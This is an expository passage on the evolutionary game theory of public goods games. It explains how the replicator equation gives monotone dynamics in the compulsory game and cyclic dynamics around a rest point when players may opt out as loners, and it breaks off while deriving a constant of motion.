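# Replicator dynamics of the public goods game: when cooperation oscillates instead of settling

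## What is the public goods game, and what does the replicator equation say about it?

The public goods game models joint effort. Each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pool, the pool is multiplied by a fixed factor, and everyone then receives an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Economists run the game in laboratory experiments, and biologists use it to study how cooperation evolves. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, gives group hunting, the building of shelters and defence against outside threats as typical examples.

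Evolutionary game theory studies how the mixture of strategies in a large population changes when such a game is played. Players need not reason well. Each has a strategy, and strategies that earn more tend to spread. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey the many rules proposed for how the mixture changes, of which the replicator equation is the best known. Often the mixture settles on a single strategy or a fixed blend. But Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, showed that the share of cooperators can rise and fall forever when players may also decline to take part. We start with the compulsory game, in which everyone must take part, because such oscillations cannot happen there.

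### Ten dollars each

Hauert and colleagues begin with a typical experiment in which six players each receive 10 dollars and may put some or all of it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among the six. Each player ends with 30 dollars if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes.

If five players contribute everything and one holds back, the pool of 50 dollars becomes 150, and each player's share is 25. The five contributors end up with 25 dollars each, and the sixth, who kept 10, has 35. Each dollar contributed becomes three, but these are split among six people, so the contributor gets back only 50 cents, whatever the others do. A player therefore always earns more by holding back, but if everyone does, they each end up with 10 dollars when they could have had 30.

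Real players are more generous than this at first. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, note that many people contribute, but that contributions decline and eventually stop over a few repetitions.

In general, let N be the group size and c the amount that a contributor pays. Let r be the enhancement factor, the number by which the pool grows before the players share it. (Other authors call r the multiplication factor or the interest rate.) Contributors are cooperators and the rest are defectors. In a group with k cooperators the payoffs are

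defector: rck/N

cooperator: rck/N − c

The game is a social dilemma when r lies between 1 and N. If everyone cooperates, each player earns (r − 1)c, and if everyone defects, each earns nothing, so mutual cooperation is better only if r exceeds 1. A cooperator gets back rc/N of their own contribution c, a net return of r/N − 1 per dollar, which is negative when r is below N. In the experiment above, the net return is 3/6 − 1, a loss of 50 cents per dollar contributed.

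The free rider in the example finishes 10 dollars ahead of each contributor in the group, but gains only 5 dollars by not contributing. In symbols, a defector earns c more than a cooperator in the same group for any r, while a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains c(1 − r/N). The gain from switching shrinks as r rises and becomes a loss once r exceeds N.

All this assumes that contributors receive a share of the return on their own contribution, which makes the game self-returning. Sigmund also treats an "others-only" version, in which each contribution is multiplied and then goes to the other N − 1 players. A contributor then loses the full c however high the enhancement factor r is, so the threshold at r = N exists only in the self-returning game.

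Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, call r the "marginal per capita return", but experimental economists usually use that term for r/N, which is the 50 cents in the example.

### The replicator equation

Take a very large population in which players use several strategies, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that uses strategy i, and Pᵢ for the average payoff of those players. The average over the whole population is P̄, the sum of all the terms xᵢPᵢ. The replicator equation is

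dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Pᵢ − P̄)

The left side is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes. The bracket on the right is that strategy's payoff minus the population average, so the share shrinks when the bracket is negative. The factor xᵢ makes growth proportional to the strategy's current share, as with compound interest. If a strategy earns 0.2 above average, its share grows at 20 percent per unit of time, which adds much less to the share when the strategy is rare than when it is common. A strategy with no users stays at zero, however high its payoff would have been.

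The equation depends only on differences in payoff. If every player gets the same extra amount, Pᵢ and P̄ rise equally and the difference between them stays the same, so we can ignore the ten dollars each player started with.

According to Sigmund, Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund named it in 1983. It began in biology, where it follows almost at once if payoff means number of offspring and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. People in an economic game do not inherit their strategies, but for them the equation can be justified by imitation instead.

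Suppose that from time to time a player meets a random member of the population and compares payoffs. If the other player did worse, nothing happens. If the other did better, the first player copies their strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference. Consider only the traffic between strategies i and j, and suppose that i earns more. Players of j make up a share xⱼ of the population, and each meets a player of i with probability xᵢ, so in a short time Δt the share that moves from j to i is

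xᵢxⱼ(Pᵢ − Pⱼ)Δt

Nobody moves the other way. If j earns more, the traffic runs from i to j, and the same expression, now negative, gives the loss to i. So it is the right net change in both cases. Adding up over all strategies j gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (sum over j of xⱼ(Pᵢ − Pⱼ))

The shares xⱼ sum to 1, so the first part of the sum is Pᵢ. The second part, the sum of xⱼPⱼ, is the population average P̄. Together they give the replicator equation. Players don't need to know the population average, which enters the equation because they meet one another at random.

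Players also do not need to know the average payoff of a strategy. If they compare only their payoffs from the last game, luck will lead some of them to switch to the strategy with the lower average. But because the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff difference, net switching in a large population is still proportional to the difference between the averages.

Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gives a reason for copying in this way. He considers players who see only their own result and that of one other player, and who want a rule that raises their expected payoff in every situation they might face. The best such rule is to copy a more successful player with a probability proportional to how much better that player did.

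Schlag adds that the replicator equation approximates a large population of such imitators "in the short run". This limit matters for oscillations, which are long-run patterns. The equation assumes an infinite population, in which chance effects cancel out. In a finite population, the effects of who happens to meet whom accumulate, and if they eliminate a strategy, imitation cannot bring it back.

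The equation also depends on the copying rule. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund point out that if players always copy anyone who did better, however small the margin, the speed of change jumps wherever two payoffs cross. If players switch to whatever strategy is best at the moment, the population moves straight toward one pure strategy until a different one becomes best. Results about the replicator equation therefore describe one plausible way of learning and need not hold for others.

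### A triangle of population states

With two strategies, the share of one is enough to describe the population, because the two shares sum to 1. The population can then be drawn as a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three strategies, the shares x, y and z again sum to 1, and the population can be drawn as a point in a triangle, called a simplex. At each corner the whole population uses one strategy, along each edge one strategy is missing, and in the middle all three have equal shares. At any point, a strategy's share is the distance from the edge opposite its corner, divided by the triangle's height.

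The replicator equation gives each point of this triangle an arrow that shows how fast and in what direction a population with those shares will move. Sigmund compares the arrows to wind and the population to a particle that drifts with it. The particle's path is called an orbit. Multiplying every speed by a positive number, even one that varies from place to place, changes how fast the particle travels but not its path. A missing strategy stays missing, so a population that starts on an edge never leaves it.

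### The compulsory game

Now let random groups of N players form in a large population of cooperators, with share x, and defectors, with share 1 − x. Everyone who comes up must play. Of a player's N − 1 co-players, (N − 1)x cooperate on average, and this number is the same for a cooperator and a defector, because the groups form at random. The average payoffs are therefore

defectors: Pd = (rc/N)(N − 1)x

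cooperators: Pc = (rc/N)(N − 1)x + rc/N − c

The contributions of others cancel when one subtracts, and only the player's own contribution is left:

Pc − Pd = c(r/N − 1)

With two strategies, a cooperator's advantage over the population average is (1 − x) times their advantage over defectors. Putting this into the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = c(r/N − 1)x(1 − x)

Hauert and McAvoy derive the same equation as a special case of a more general game. The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so the sign of r/N − 1 determines whether cooperation grows or declines. If r is below N, the share of cooperators falls towards zero from any starting point short of full cooperation. If r is above N, it rises towards 1 from any starting point above zero. If r equals N, the share doesn't change.

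Solving the equation shows that the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes exponentially at the rate c(r/N − 1). With six players, a tripled pool and c set to 1, the rate is −1/2, so a population that starts with 90 percent cooperators is down to 10 percent after about 8.8 units of time. Over that time the average payoff, (r − 1)cx, falls steadily from 1.8 to 0.2, even though every player who switches copies someone who was doing better.

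When r is above N, cooperators spread even though defectors still earn c more than the cooperators in their own group. Take groups of two, with r = 3, c = 1 and equal shares of both types. In a mixed pair, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5, but two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. Each player meets either type half the time, so cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. Cooperators therefore earn less than defectors in every mixed pair but more overall. Hauert and McAvoy call this reversal Simpson's paradox, the term statisticians use. They also remark that withholding a contribution is now an act of spite, since the defector gives up money in order to cost the others more.

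The threshold moves a little in a finite population. A cooperator cannot be their own co-player, so defectors find slightly more cooperators around them than cooperators do. For a population of M players, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, give the condition for selection to favour cooperation as

r > N(M − 1)/(M − N)

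They derive the condition for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom, and for rare random changes of strategy. In groups of five from a population of 100, r must exceed about 5.2 instead of 5. As the population size M grows, the condition approaches r > N. When the group includes the whole population, no enhancement factor is high enough. Hauert and McAvoy explain that cooperators then have no separate groups in which to make up their losses, and every defector earns c more than every cooperator.

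### Why two strategies cannot cycle

So a higher enhancement factor can reverse the outcome of the compulsory game but cannot make it oscillate, for reasons that have little to do with public goods.

Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators can only keep moving in one direction or stay constant, so it cannot oscillate. To oscillate, it would have to pass through some value, say 40 percent, once while rising and again while falling. But the equation gives only one rate of change for a population with 40 percent cooperators. If that rate is positive, the share rises every time it reaches 40 percent. If it is negative, the share falls every time, and if it is zero, the share stays at 40 percent.

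The argument works for any payoffs, as long as there are two strategies and their shares alone determine what happens next. Sigmund finds only four possible outcomes when the payoffs of two strategies depend linearly on their shares: nothing changes, one strategy takes over, both persist in a stable mixture, or the winner depends on the starting point. Only the first two can occur in the ordinary compulsory game.

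More complicated public goods games do reach the other outcomes. Hauert and McAvoy let the enhancement factor depend on the number of contributors. With eight players and a factor that rises from 3 for a lone contributor to 7 when everyone contributes, their formula predicts that cooperation takes over if cooperators make up more than 62.5 percent of the population, and that defection takes over if they make up less. *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) shows that more general payoffs can produce up to N − 1 mixed states at which the population can rest, alternately attracting and repelling. Even then, the population cannot cycle, because it can only move along a line.

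A population with two strategies can still oscillate if it changes in large steps, one generation at a time, or if players respond to old information, because it can then overshoot an equilibrium and jump back. The replicator equation is continuous and has no memory, so oscillation within it needs a second variable. A third strategy supplies one, since three shares that sum to 1 leave two free to vary. So does a population density that changes with what the players earn, even if there are only two strategies. Neither guarantees a cycle, but the range of possible behaviour is much wider. Sigmund counts about a hundred patterns for three strategies, compared with four for two.

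### What "stable" means

When a population does go round, it makes sense to ask whether the motion is stable, and the answer turns on a few definitions.

A rest point is a population state at which no strategy's share changes. Every corner of the triangle is a rest point, because a population with only one strategy has nothing else to copy. A small change in the shares may still drive the population away from a rest point. In the compulsory game with r below N, for example, full cooperation is a rest point, but introducing a few defectors is enough to make cooperation collapse.

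A rest point is asymptotically stable if nearby states stay near it and eventually return to it, as a marble at the bottom of a bowl with friction settles back after a push. Full defection is asymptotically stable when r is below N, so if a few cooperators are added to the population, they disappear.

A state is neutrally stable if nearby states stay close to it without returning to it. A marble on a level table is an example, since it stays wherever one puts it. In the compulsory game with r = N, every mixture is neutrally stable.

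A center is a neutrally stable rest point surrounded by closed orbits. A population near a center behaves like a pendulum without friction. The pendulum swings forever, and the further it is first pulled, the larger its swings. The population likewise keeps returning to its earlier state, and a disturbance moves it to a neighbouring orbit, where it stays.

In rock-scissors-paper, when the loser pays the winner one dollar, the rest point with equal thirds of each strategy is a center. Sigmund shows that this depends on a win bringing in exactly what a loss costs. If a win brings in more, the orbits spiral in and the rest point becomes asymptotically stable. If it brings in less, they spiral outwards towards the edges of the triangle.

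A limit cycle is a closed orbit with no other closed orbits in its immediate neighbourhood. If it is stable, nearby states move towards it. In a pendulum clock, for example, friction reduces a swing that is slightly too wide and the mechanism builds up one that is slightly too narrow, so the clock settles into the same swing either way. An undisturbed population that repeats itself exactly could be on a limit cycle or on an orbit around a center. After a disturbance, a population on a stable limit cycle returns to its original orbit, while one near a center stays on a new orbit.

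## How does the option to stay out create a cycle, and why must the factor exceed 2?

In his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each hunter does better by shirking and turning up for dinner, but if they all shirk there is no dinner. Hauert and colleagues retell the story because it contains a choice that the compulsory game leaves out: a hunter can also leave the party and catch a hare alone. Their optional game adds this choice. (It is unrelated to the two-person game that game theorists call the stag hunt.)

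### The rules of the optional game

From time to time, N random members of a large population are invited to play. Some are loners, who always decline and earn a fixed payoff σ. The rest form a group of S players. Their contributions go into a pool, the pool grows by the factor r, and the S players share it equally. Loners get none of it. In *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009) therefore prefer the name "joint effort game", since economists reserve "public good" for goods that nobody can keep others from using.

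Let each contribution be 1, so that all payoffs are in units of the cost. In a group of S players with k cooperators, the payoffs are

defector: rk/S

cooperator: rk/S − 1

loner: σ

The first two are the payoffs of the compulsory game with S in place of N. The number of people invited is fixed, but the number who take part now varies from game to game.

The game needs at least two participants, so if only one of the N players is willing to join, that player has to act as a loner and earns σ, whether or not they meant to contribute.

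The loner's payoff lies between 0, which each player earns in a group of defectors, and r − 1, which each player earns in a group of cooperators. Staying out is therefore better than joining defectors but worse than joining cooperators.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) stress in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* that each player has a strategy before the sample forms and keeps it whatever the group looks like. A cooperator therefore cannot wait for a small group or avoid a bad one.

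This makes the model different from earlier work on optional games. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, let people choose whether to enter a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person form of the same conflict. In their laboratory experiments, this freedom raised total earnings and improved the position of intending cooperators relative to intending defectors. The intending cooperators could not recognise defectors, but they were more willing to enter, so they met each other more often.

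In 1995, John Batali and Philip Kitcher compared the evolution of altruism in optional and compulsory games. In *Games Social Animals Play* (1999), Kitcher recalls another mechanism from his earlier analysis, in which animals can choose their partners and opt out, so their present conduct affects their future payoffs. Neither effect can occur in the game of Hauert and colleagues, because cooperators and defectors are equally willing to take part, they meet at random, and they have no memory. Any advantage for cooperators therefore has to come from the size of the groups.

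### Three populations and their invaders

With groups of up to five (N = 5), a tripled pool (r = 3) and a loner's payoff of 1 (σ = 1), a player in a full group of cooperators earns 2, a loner earns 1, and a player in a group of defectors earns 0.

If almost everyone cooperates, a cooperator earns 2. A rare defector meets four cooperators and earns 3 × 4/5, or 2.4, so defectors spread. Because nearly everyone takes part, the population behaves as in the compulsory game with r below N.

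If almost everyone defects, the defectors earn close to 0. A rare cooperator gets back 0.6 of their own contribution and loses 0.4. A rare loner earns 1, more than either, so loners spread.

If almost everyone is a loner, a player willing to take part usually finds no partner and earns 1, as loners do. If a few cooperators then appear without any defectors, two who land in the same sample earn 2 each. This is more than a loner's 1, so cooperators spread and the population returns to where it began.

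These three takeovers run along the edges of the triangle of population states, from all-cooperate to all-defect to all-loner and back to all-cooperate. A loop of orbits like this, joining several rest points, is called a heteroclinic cycle. As in rock-scissors-paper, each strategy beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

On each edge, however, one strategy is missing. When all three are present and loners are common, defectors can return to the game as easily as cooperators can, so cooperators must outdo both defectors and loners. In *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, Hauert and colleagues call this the only counterintuitive part of the cycle, since defectors earn more than cooperators in every group.

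### Small groups and Simpson's paradox

In a group of S players, a contributor gets back r/S times their own contribution, so contributing increases a player's payoff when S is smaller than r. If the pool is tripled (r = 3), a contributor in a pair gets back 1.5 for each 1 they put in. In a group of three they break even on their own contribution, and in larger groups they lose part of it.

In a mixed pair, the defector earns more than the cooperator, so cooperators can earn more only on average across all groups. This is Simpson's paradox, as in the compulsory game when r is above N.

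Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten and r = 5. One group has eight cooperators and two defectors. Its pool gives everyone 8 × 5/10 = 4, so cooperators net 3 each and defectors 4. The other group has two cooperators and eight defectors. Its pool gives everyone 1, so cooperators net 0 and defectors 1. Defectors get 1 more than cooperators in both groups, but across the two groups the ten cooperators average (8 × 3 + 2 × 0)/10 = 2.4 and the ten defectors average (2 × 4 + 8 × 1)/10 = 1.6.

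The cooperators earn more on average because most of them are in the group with more cooperators. Counting themselves, they have an average of 6.8 cooperators in their group, while the defectors have 3.2. Each contribution is worth 0.5 to every member, so the 3.6 extra contributions give cooperators 1.8 more, which exceeds the contribution's cost of 1.

The example is a little misleading about the optional game, because random sampling does not sort people like this. As in the compulsory game, the only difference is the cooperator's own contribution, so the gap is one contribution instead of 3.6. Each contribution is worth r/S to each member. In random groups of ten with r = 5, a contribution returns 0.5 to the cooperator but costs 1, so cooperators would average less than defectors.

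Under random sampling, then, the reversal requires groups smaller than r, which loners create by not joining. The table shows how likely a willing player is to end up in a group of each size when N = 5, and how much that player gains or loses by contributing in it when r = 3.

| Players taking part (S) | Net gain from contributing (r/S − 1) | Probability with 10% loners | Probability with 90% loners |
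|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | none | 0.01% | 65.61% |
| 2 | +0.50 | 0.36% | 29.16% |
| 3 | 0 | 4.86% | 4.86% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 29.16% | 0.36% |
| 5 | −0.40 | 65.61% | 0.01% |

With 10 percent loners, almost all groups have four or five players, and a cooperator earns 0.33 less than a defector on average. With 90 percent loners, most games that take place are between two players, and a cooperator earns 0.14 more on average. The advantage is small because two times out of three the player finds no partner, and then cooperators and defectors earn the same.

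### The average payoffs

The same calculation works for any group size and any mixture of strategies. Take one player who is willing to take part. Each of the other N − 1 people in the sample is willing with probability 1 − z, where z is the share of loners. The probability that the group has exactly S members is

p(S) = C(N − 1, S − 1) × (1 − z)^(S−1) × z^(N−S)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. In particular, p(1) = z^(N−1) is the chance that nobody else is willing.

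Suppose the player is a defector. Each of the S − 1 co-players is a cooperator with probability f = x/(x + y), the share of cooperators among those willing to take part. The defector can expect (S − 1)f cooperators in the group, each of whom adds r/S to the defector's payoff. The expected payoff in a group of S is therefore

rf(S − 1)/S = rf(1 − 1/S)

To average this over all group sizes, one needs the average of 1/S, which is the sum of p(S)/S. Here a standard identity helps: C(N − 1, S − 1)/S equals C(N, S)/N. It turns the sum into

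[1/(N(1 − z))] × (sum over S from 1 to N of C(N, S) × (1 − z)^S × z^(N−S))

The sum in the round brackets is the probability that N random people include at least one who is willing, which is 1 − z^N. So the average of 1/S is

A = (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))

and the defector's average payoff is

Pd = σz^(N−1) + rf(1 − A)

The first term is for the times when the player finds no partner and collects σ. The second covers the games that take place. (The case S = 1 adds nothing to it, because 1 − 1/S is then zero.)

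Now let the same player cooperate, with the same co-players. They pay 1 and get back r/S, so they earn 1 − r/S less than they would have earned by defecting. This applies only if S is at least 2, since a lone volunteer gets σ either way. The average advantage of defectors over cooperators is therefore

F(z) = Pd − Pc = sum over S from 2 to N of p(S) × (1 − r/S)

If the sum started at S = 1, it would equal 1 − rA. The extra term would be z^(N−1) × (1 − r), and subtracting it gives

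F(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

With a contribution of c instead of 1, the advantage is cF(z).

This formula contains neither the share of cooperators f nor the loner's payoff σ, so for a given r and N, whether cooperators do better or worse than defectors depends only on how many people stay out. Without loners, F(0) = 1 − r/N, which is the defectors' advantage in the compulsory game. As z approaches 1, F(z) approaches zero, because hardly anyone gets to play.

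### Why the factor must exceed 2

When nearly everyone is a loner, a willing player who finds any partners almost always finds just one. In the example with N = 5, pairs make up 85 percent of a willing player's games when 90 percent of the population are loners, and 98.5 percent when 99 percent are. In a pair, a contribution of 1 returns r/2 to the contributor. If r is above 2, this is a profit, and cooperators earn more than defectors. If r is below 2, contributing makes a loss in groups of every size, because larger groups return even less than a pair.

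This proves half of the result. F(z) is a sum of terms p(S) × (1 − r/S) with S at least 2. For r below 2, every term is positive. For r = 2, the term for pairs is zero and the terms for larger groups, which exist because N exceeds r, are positive. So for r ≤ 2, F(z) is positive for every z below 1, and defectors always have the advantage over cooperators.

Suppose instead that r lies between 2 and N. Contributors then gain in groups smaller than r and lose in groups larger than r, and F(z) is zero when the expected gains and losses balance. Let t = (1 − z)/z be the ratio of willing players to loners. The probability of a group of size S is proportional to C(N − 1, S − 1) × t^(S−1), so as t rises, larger groups become more likely relative to smaller ones. The ratio of expected losses to expected gains therefore rises steadily, from near zero when almost everyone is a loner to arbitrarily large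 values as the loners disappear. It equals 1 exactly once, so F has exactly one root between 0 and 1, which Hauert and colleagues call ẑ. Defectors do better than cooperators when z is below ẑ and worse when it is above.

Their own proof uses the curvature of G(z) = (1 − z)F(z), which has the same roots as F between 0 and 1. At z = 0 it equals 1 − r/N, which is positive, and at z = 1 it is zero. Its second derivative is

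G″(z) = (N − 1)z^(N−3) × [(N − 2)(r − 1) − z(Nr − N − r)]

The expression in square brackets is linear in z. It is positive at z = 0 and equals 2 − r at z = 1, so for r above 2 it changes sign once, and G bends upwards first and downwards afterwards. Because the slope of G is zero at z = 1, G must rise towards zero from below on the part that bends downwards, so it has no root there. On the part that bends upwards, G goes from a positive value to a negative one, and a curve of that shape can cross zero only once.

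The threshold is 2 because the smallest group that can play has two members. If the game needed at least three participants, the factor would have to exceed 3. If a lone volunteer could invest in the pool and collect the whole return, any factor above 1 would be enough.

For r of 2 or less, the cycle along the edges of the triangle still exists, but a population with all three strategies cannot keep cycling, because the share of cooperators among the willing players only falls. Once that share is low enough, taking part earns less than staying out, and the population moves to the all-loner corner. Hauert and colleagues show this for N = 5, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5. The corner is unstable, though. If chance introduces a few willing players who are mostly cooperators, they earn more than the loners and multiply, until defectors overtake them and everyone withdraws again. An orbit like this, which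 leaves a rest point and returns to it, is called homoclinic. Cooperation appears in brief bursts, each set off by a new disturbance.

### The rest point Q

For r between 2 and N, there is one mixture of all three strategies at which no share changes, because cooperators, defectors and loners all earn the same. Cooperators and defectors earn the same only if the share of loners is ẑ, so we only need to find the share of cooperators among the rest.

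There is a short way to do this. Each contribution costs 1 and produces r for the group as a whole, so a group with k cooperators makes a net profit of (r − 1)k, or (r − 1)k/S per member. On average a fraction f of the members are cooperators, whatever the size of the group. Willing players who find a game therefore earn (r − 1)f on average, and those who do not find one earn σ, like the loners. For taking part to be exactly as good as staying out, (r − 1)f must equal σ. This gives f = σ/(r − 1), which lies between 0 and 1 because σ lies between 0 and r − 1. The shares at the rest point, which Hauert and colleagues call Q, are

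cooperators: x̂ = [σ/(r − 1)] × (1 − ẑ)

defectors: ŷ = [1 − σ/(r − 1)] × (1 − ẑ)

loners: ẑ

For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, setting F(z) to zero and multiplying by 5 gives

7z⁴ − 3z³ − 3z² − 3z + 2 = 0

One solution is z = 1, where nobody plays. Dividing by z − 1 leaves 7z³ + 4z² + z − 2 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.461. Since σ/(r − 1) is 1/2, the remaining 53.9 percent of the population splits evenly between cooperators and defectors, about 26.9 percent each.

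At Q, contributors' expected gains and losses balance. A willing player ends up in a pair about 21 percent of the time, in a group of three 37 percent, in a group of four 29 percent and in a group of five 8 percent. In the remaining 5 percent of cases there is no game. Pairs give contributors an expected gain of 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.106. Their expected losses are 0.072 from groups of four and 0.034 from groups of five, which add up to the same amount.

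*Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) gives the rule of thumb that cooperators do better than defectors once the typical group is smaller than r. In this example, the two do equally well when the average game has about 3.3 players, slightly more than r = 3. A player gains twice as much by contributing in a pair as they lose by contributing in a group of four, so the gains from a few pairs offset the losses from a larger number of bigger groups.

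Away from Q, two thresholds determine how the population changes. The ratio of cooperators to defectors rises when loners make up more than 46.1 percent of the population and falls when they make up less. Loners become rarer when more than half of the willing players are cooperators, and more common when fewer than half are.

When there are few loners and most of the willing are cooperators, defectors gain on cooperators. Once cooperators are less than half of the willing, people begin to withdraw. When loners pass 46.1 percent of the population, groups are so small that cooperators start to gain on defectors, though at first they still lose ground to loners. If 90 percent of the population are loners and a fifth of the willing are cooperators, a cooperator in a pair averages 0.8 and a defector 0.3, while a loner gets 1. Both willing types shrink, but defectors shrink faster, so the cooperators'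 share of the willing rises. In pairs, a cooperator does better than a loner once that share exceeds a third. When it exceeds half, the willing have a higher average payoff than loners, and groups begin to grow. Eventually loners fall below 46.1 percent, and defectors regain their advantage.

The population therefore circles around Q. Hauert and colleagues prove that it returns exactly to its starting point, although these comparisons alone do not rule out a spiral inwards or outwards.

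### When contributors get nothing back

Escaping the dilemma depends on contributors receiving part of their own contribution. De Silva and colleagues report that a well-meaning colleague called this a "sleight of hand". In a small enough group, contributing is in the player's own interest, so cooperation there is hardly surprising.

One can test the objection with the others-only game, in which each contribution goes to the other participants. De Silva and colleagues trace this version to experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in 1986. He wanted to study very large groups, in which a contribution returns almost nothing to the contributor, but he could only run experiments with small ones. Removing the contributor's own share reproduced this feature in a small group.

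The payoffs are simpler here. In a group of S players, a defector expects (S − 1)f cooperators among the co-players, and each of them gives r/(S − 1) to every other member. The defector's expected return is therefore rf, regardless of the size of the group. A cooperator has the same return and pays 1, provided that there is a game at all, which happens with probability 1 − z^(N−1). So the defectors' advantage is

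Pd − Pc = 1 − z^(N−1)

This is positive for every z below 1 and does not depend on the enhancement factor r. A game between two players is now a prisoner's dilemma however high r is. Sigmund concludes that there is no rest point with all three strategies at any r, and that the dynamics look like those of the self-returning game with r of 2 or less. The cycle along the edges remains, because cooperators who meet only each other still earn r − 1 and do better than loners. But a population that contains all three strategies ends up with only loners, apart from occasional bursts of cooperation.

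The objection is therefore right about what sustains the oscillations in the replicator equation. They require games small enough that contributing raises the contributor's own payoff, and without self-return no such games exist. De Silva and colleagues reply that even in the others-only game, a small group may happen to consist mostly of contributors, whose high payoffs lead others to imitate them. That can happen by chance in a finite population, but in an infinite one these chance differences average out and defectors continue to earn more.

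Jeffrey Fletcher and Martin Zwick argue that the two kinds of game differ less than people suppose. Selection depends on how a player does relative to others, and even a contributor who profits earns less than the defectors in the same group. This is also true of the optional game, where cooperators spread only because their contributions raise the returns of their small groups.

Whether self-return is a fair assumption depends on the joint effort. People who help build a shelter also sleep in it, and a hunter who helps bring down a stag eats some of it. In such efforts, contributors get a return from their own contributions, and this return shrinks as more people join.

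## Why does every population above the threshold return to where it started?

When r is between 2 and N, the population circles around the rest point Q and returns exactly to its starting mixture. Hauert and colleagues prove this by finding a function of the three shares that stays constant along the path.

### From a triangle to a square

Two variables are enough to describe the population. A convenient pair is the share of loners, z, which determines whether cooperators do better than defectors, and the share of cooperators among the willing, f, which determines whether the willing do better than loners. The shares of cooperators and defectors are then x = f(1 − z) and y = (1 − f)(1 − z).

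Both f and z run from 0 to 1, so the population is now a point in a square. There are no cooperators on the left edge (f = 0), no defectors on the right edge (f = 1), and no loners on the bottom edge (z = 0). On the top edge (z = 1) everyone is a loner, so f is undefined and the whole edge represents a single population, the all-loner corner of the triangle.

The replicator equation tells us how f and z change. Among the willing, cooperators compete only with defectors, so f follows the same rule as in a game with two strategies: it changes at the rate f(1 − f) times the cooperators' payoff advantage. That advantage is −F(z), so, writing f′ for the rate of change of f,

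f′ = −f(1 − f)F(z)

For z, we need the advantage of loners over willing players. The willing earn (r − 1)f on average if they find a game, which happens with probability 1 − z^(N−1), and otherwise the same as loners. Loners are therefore ahead by [σ − (r − 1)f](1 − z^(N−1)). Their advantage over the whole population, which includes the loners themselves, is 1 − z times as large. Multiplying by z gives

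z′ = [σ − (r − 1)f] z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))

### Small oscillations

The usual way to study a rest point is to look at small deviations from it. Let a be the deviation of f from its value at Q, and b the deviation of z. If both are small, one can ignore their squares and products, and the two equations become

a′ = Ab

b′ = −Ba

with A = f(1 − f)|F′(z)| and B = (r − 1)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)), both taken at Q. Here F′ is the slope of F, which is negative at Q because defectors lose their advantage there as loners become more common.

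A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equations. The deviations follow sine waves with an angular frequency ω, where

ω² = AB = f(1 − f)(r − 1)|F′(z)|z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))

For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, Q lies at f = 0.5 and z = 0.461, and the slope of F there is about −0.987. So A is 0.25 × 0.987, or 0.247, and B is 2 × 0.461 × 0.539 × 0.955, or 0.474. Their product is 0.117, which makes ω about 0.342. One oscillation takes 2π/ω, or about 18.4 time units. The share of cooperators among the willing peaks a quarter of a cycle, or 4.6 time units, before participation does.

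### Why the eigenvalues do not settle the matter

The eigenvalues at Q are iω and −iω. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which deviations from Q grow or shrink, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation around Q. Both real parts are zero, so in this approximation the population neither approaches Q nor moves away from it.

But the approximation leaves out the squares and products, which is usually harmless because they are much smaller than the remaining terms close to the rest point. When the real parts are zero, however, the remaining terms produce no growth or decay, and even a tiny effect from the omitted ones can add up over many turns. The Hartman-Grobman theorem, which justifies the approximation, therefore applies only if no eigenvalue has a zero real part, as Venturi explains in *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems*.

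An electrical circuit in the textbook chapter *Applications in Circuit Theory* shows what can go wrong. Its current p and voltage q obey

p′ = q − p³

q′ = −p

The circuit's eigenvalues are i and −i, and without the term p³ it would oscillate forever. With it, (p² + q²)/2, half the squared distance from the rest point, changes at the rate −p⁴, so the oscillations die out. If the first equation had + p³ instead, the oscillations would grow, even though the eigenvalues would be the same.

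The index, a topological measure, does not settle the question either. It counts how often the direction of motion turns along a small loop around a rest point. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, note that the index distinguishes a saddle from a rest point with rotation around it, but cannot tell a center from a spiral. To distinguish those two, they use a conserved quantity, as Hauert and colleagues do.

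### A constant of motion

Both rates of change become simpler after division by

f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))

This expression is positive everywhere inside the square, so the division leaves the orbits unchanged. What remains is

f′ = −g(z), where g(z) = F(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))]

z′ = l(f), where l(f) = [σ − (r − 1)f]/[f(1 − f)]

The change in f now depends only on z, and the change in z only on f. Let G(z) be a function whose slope is g(z), let L(f) be a function whose slope is l(f), and let H be their sum, G(z) + L(f). (Hauert and colleagues use the letter G twice. This G is different from the function (1 − z)F(z) in their proof that F has a single root.) Along any path, H changes at the rate

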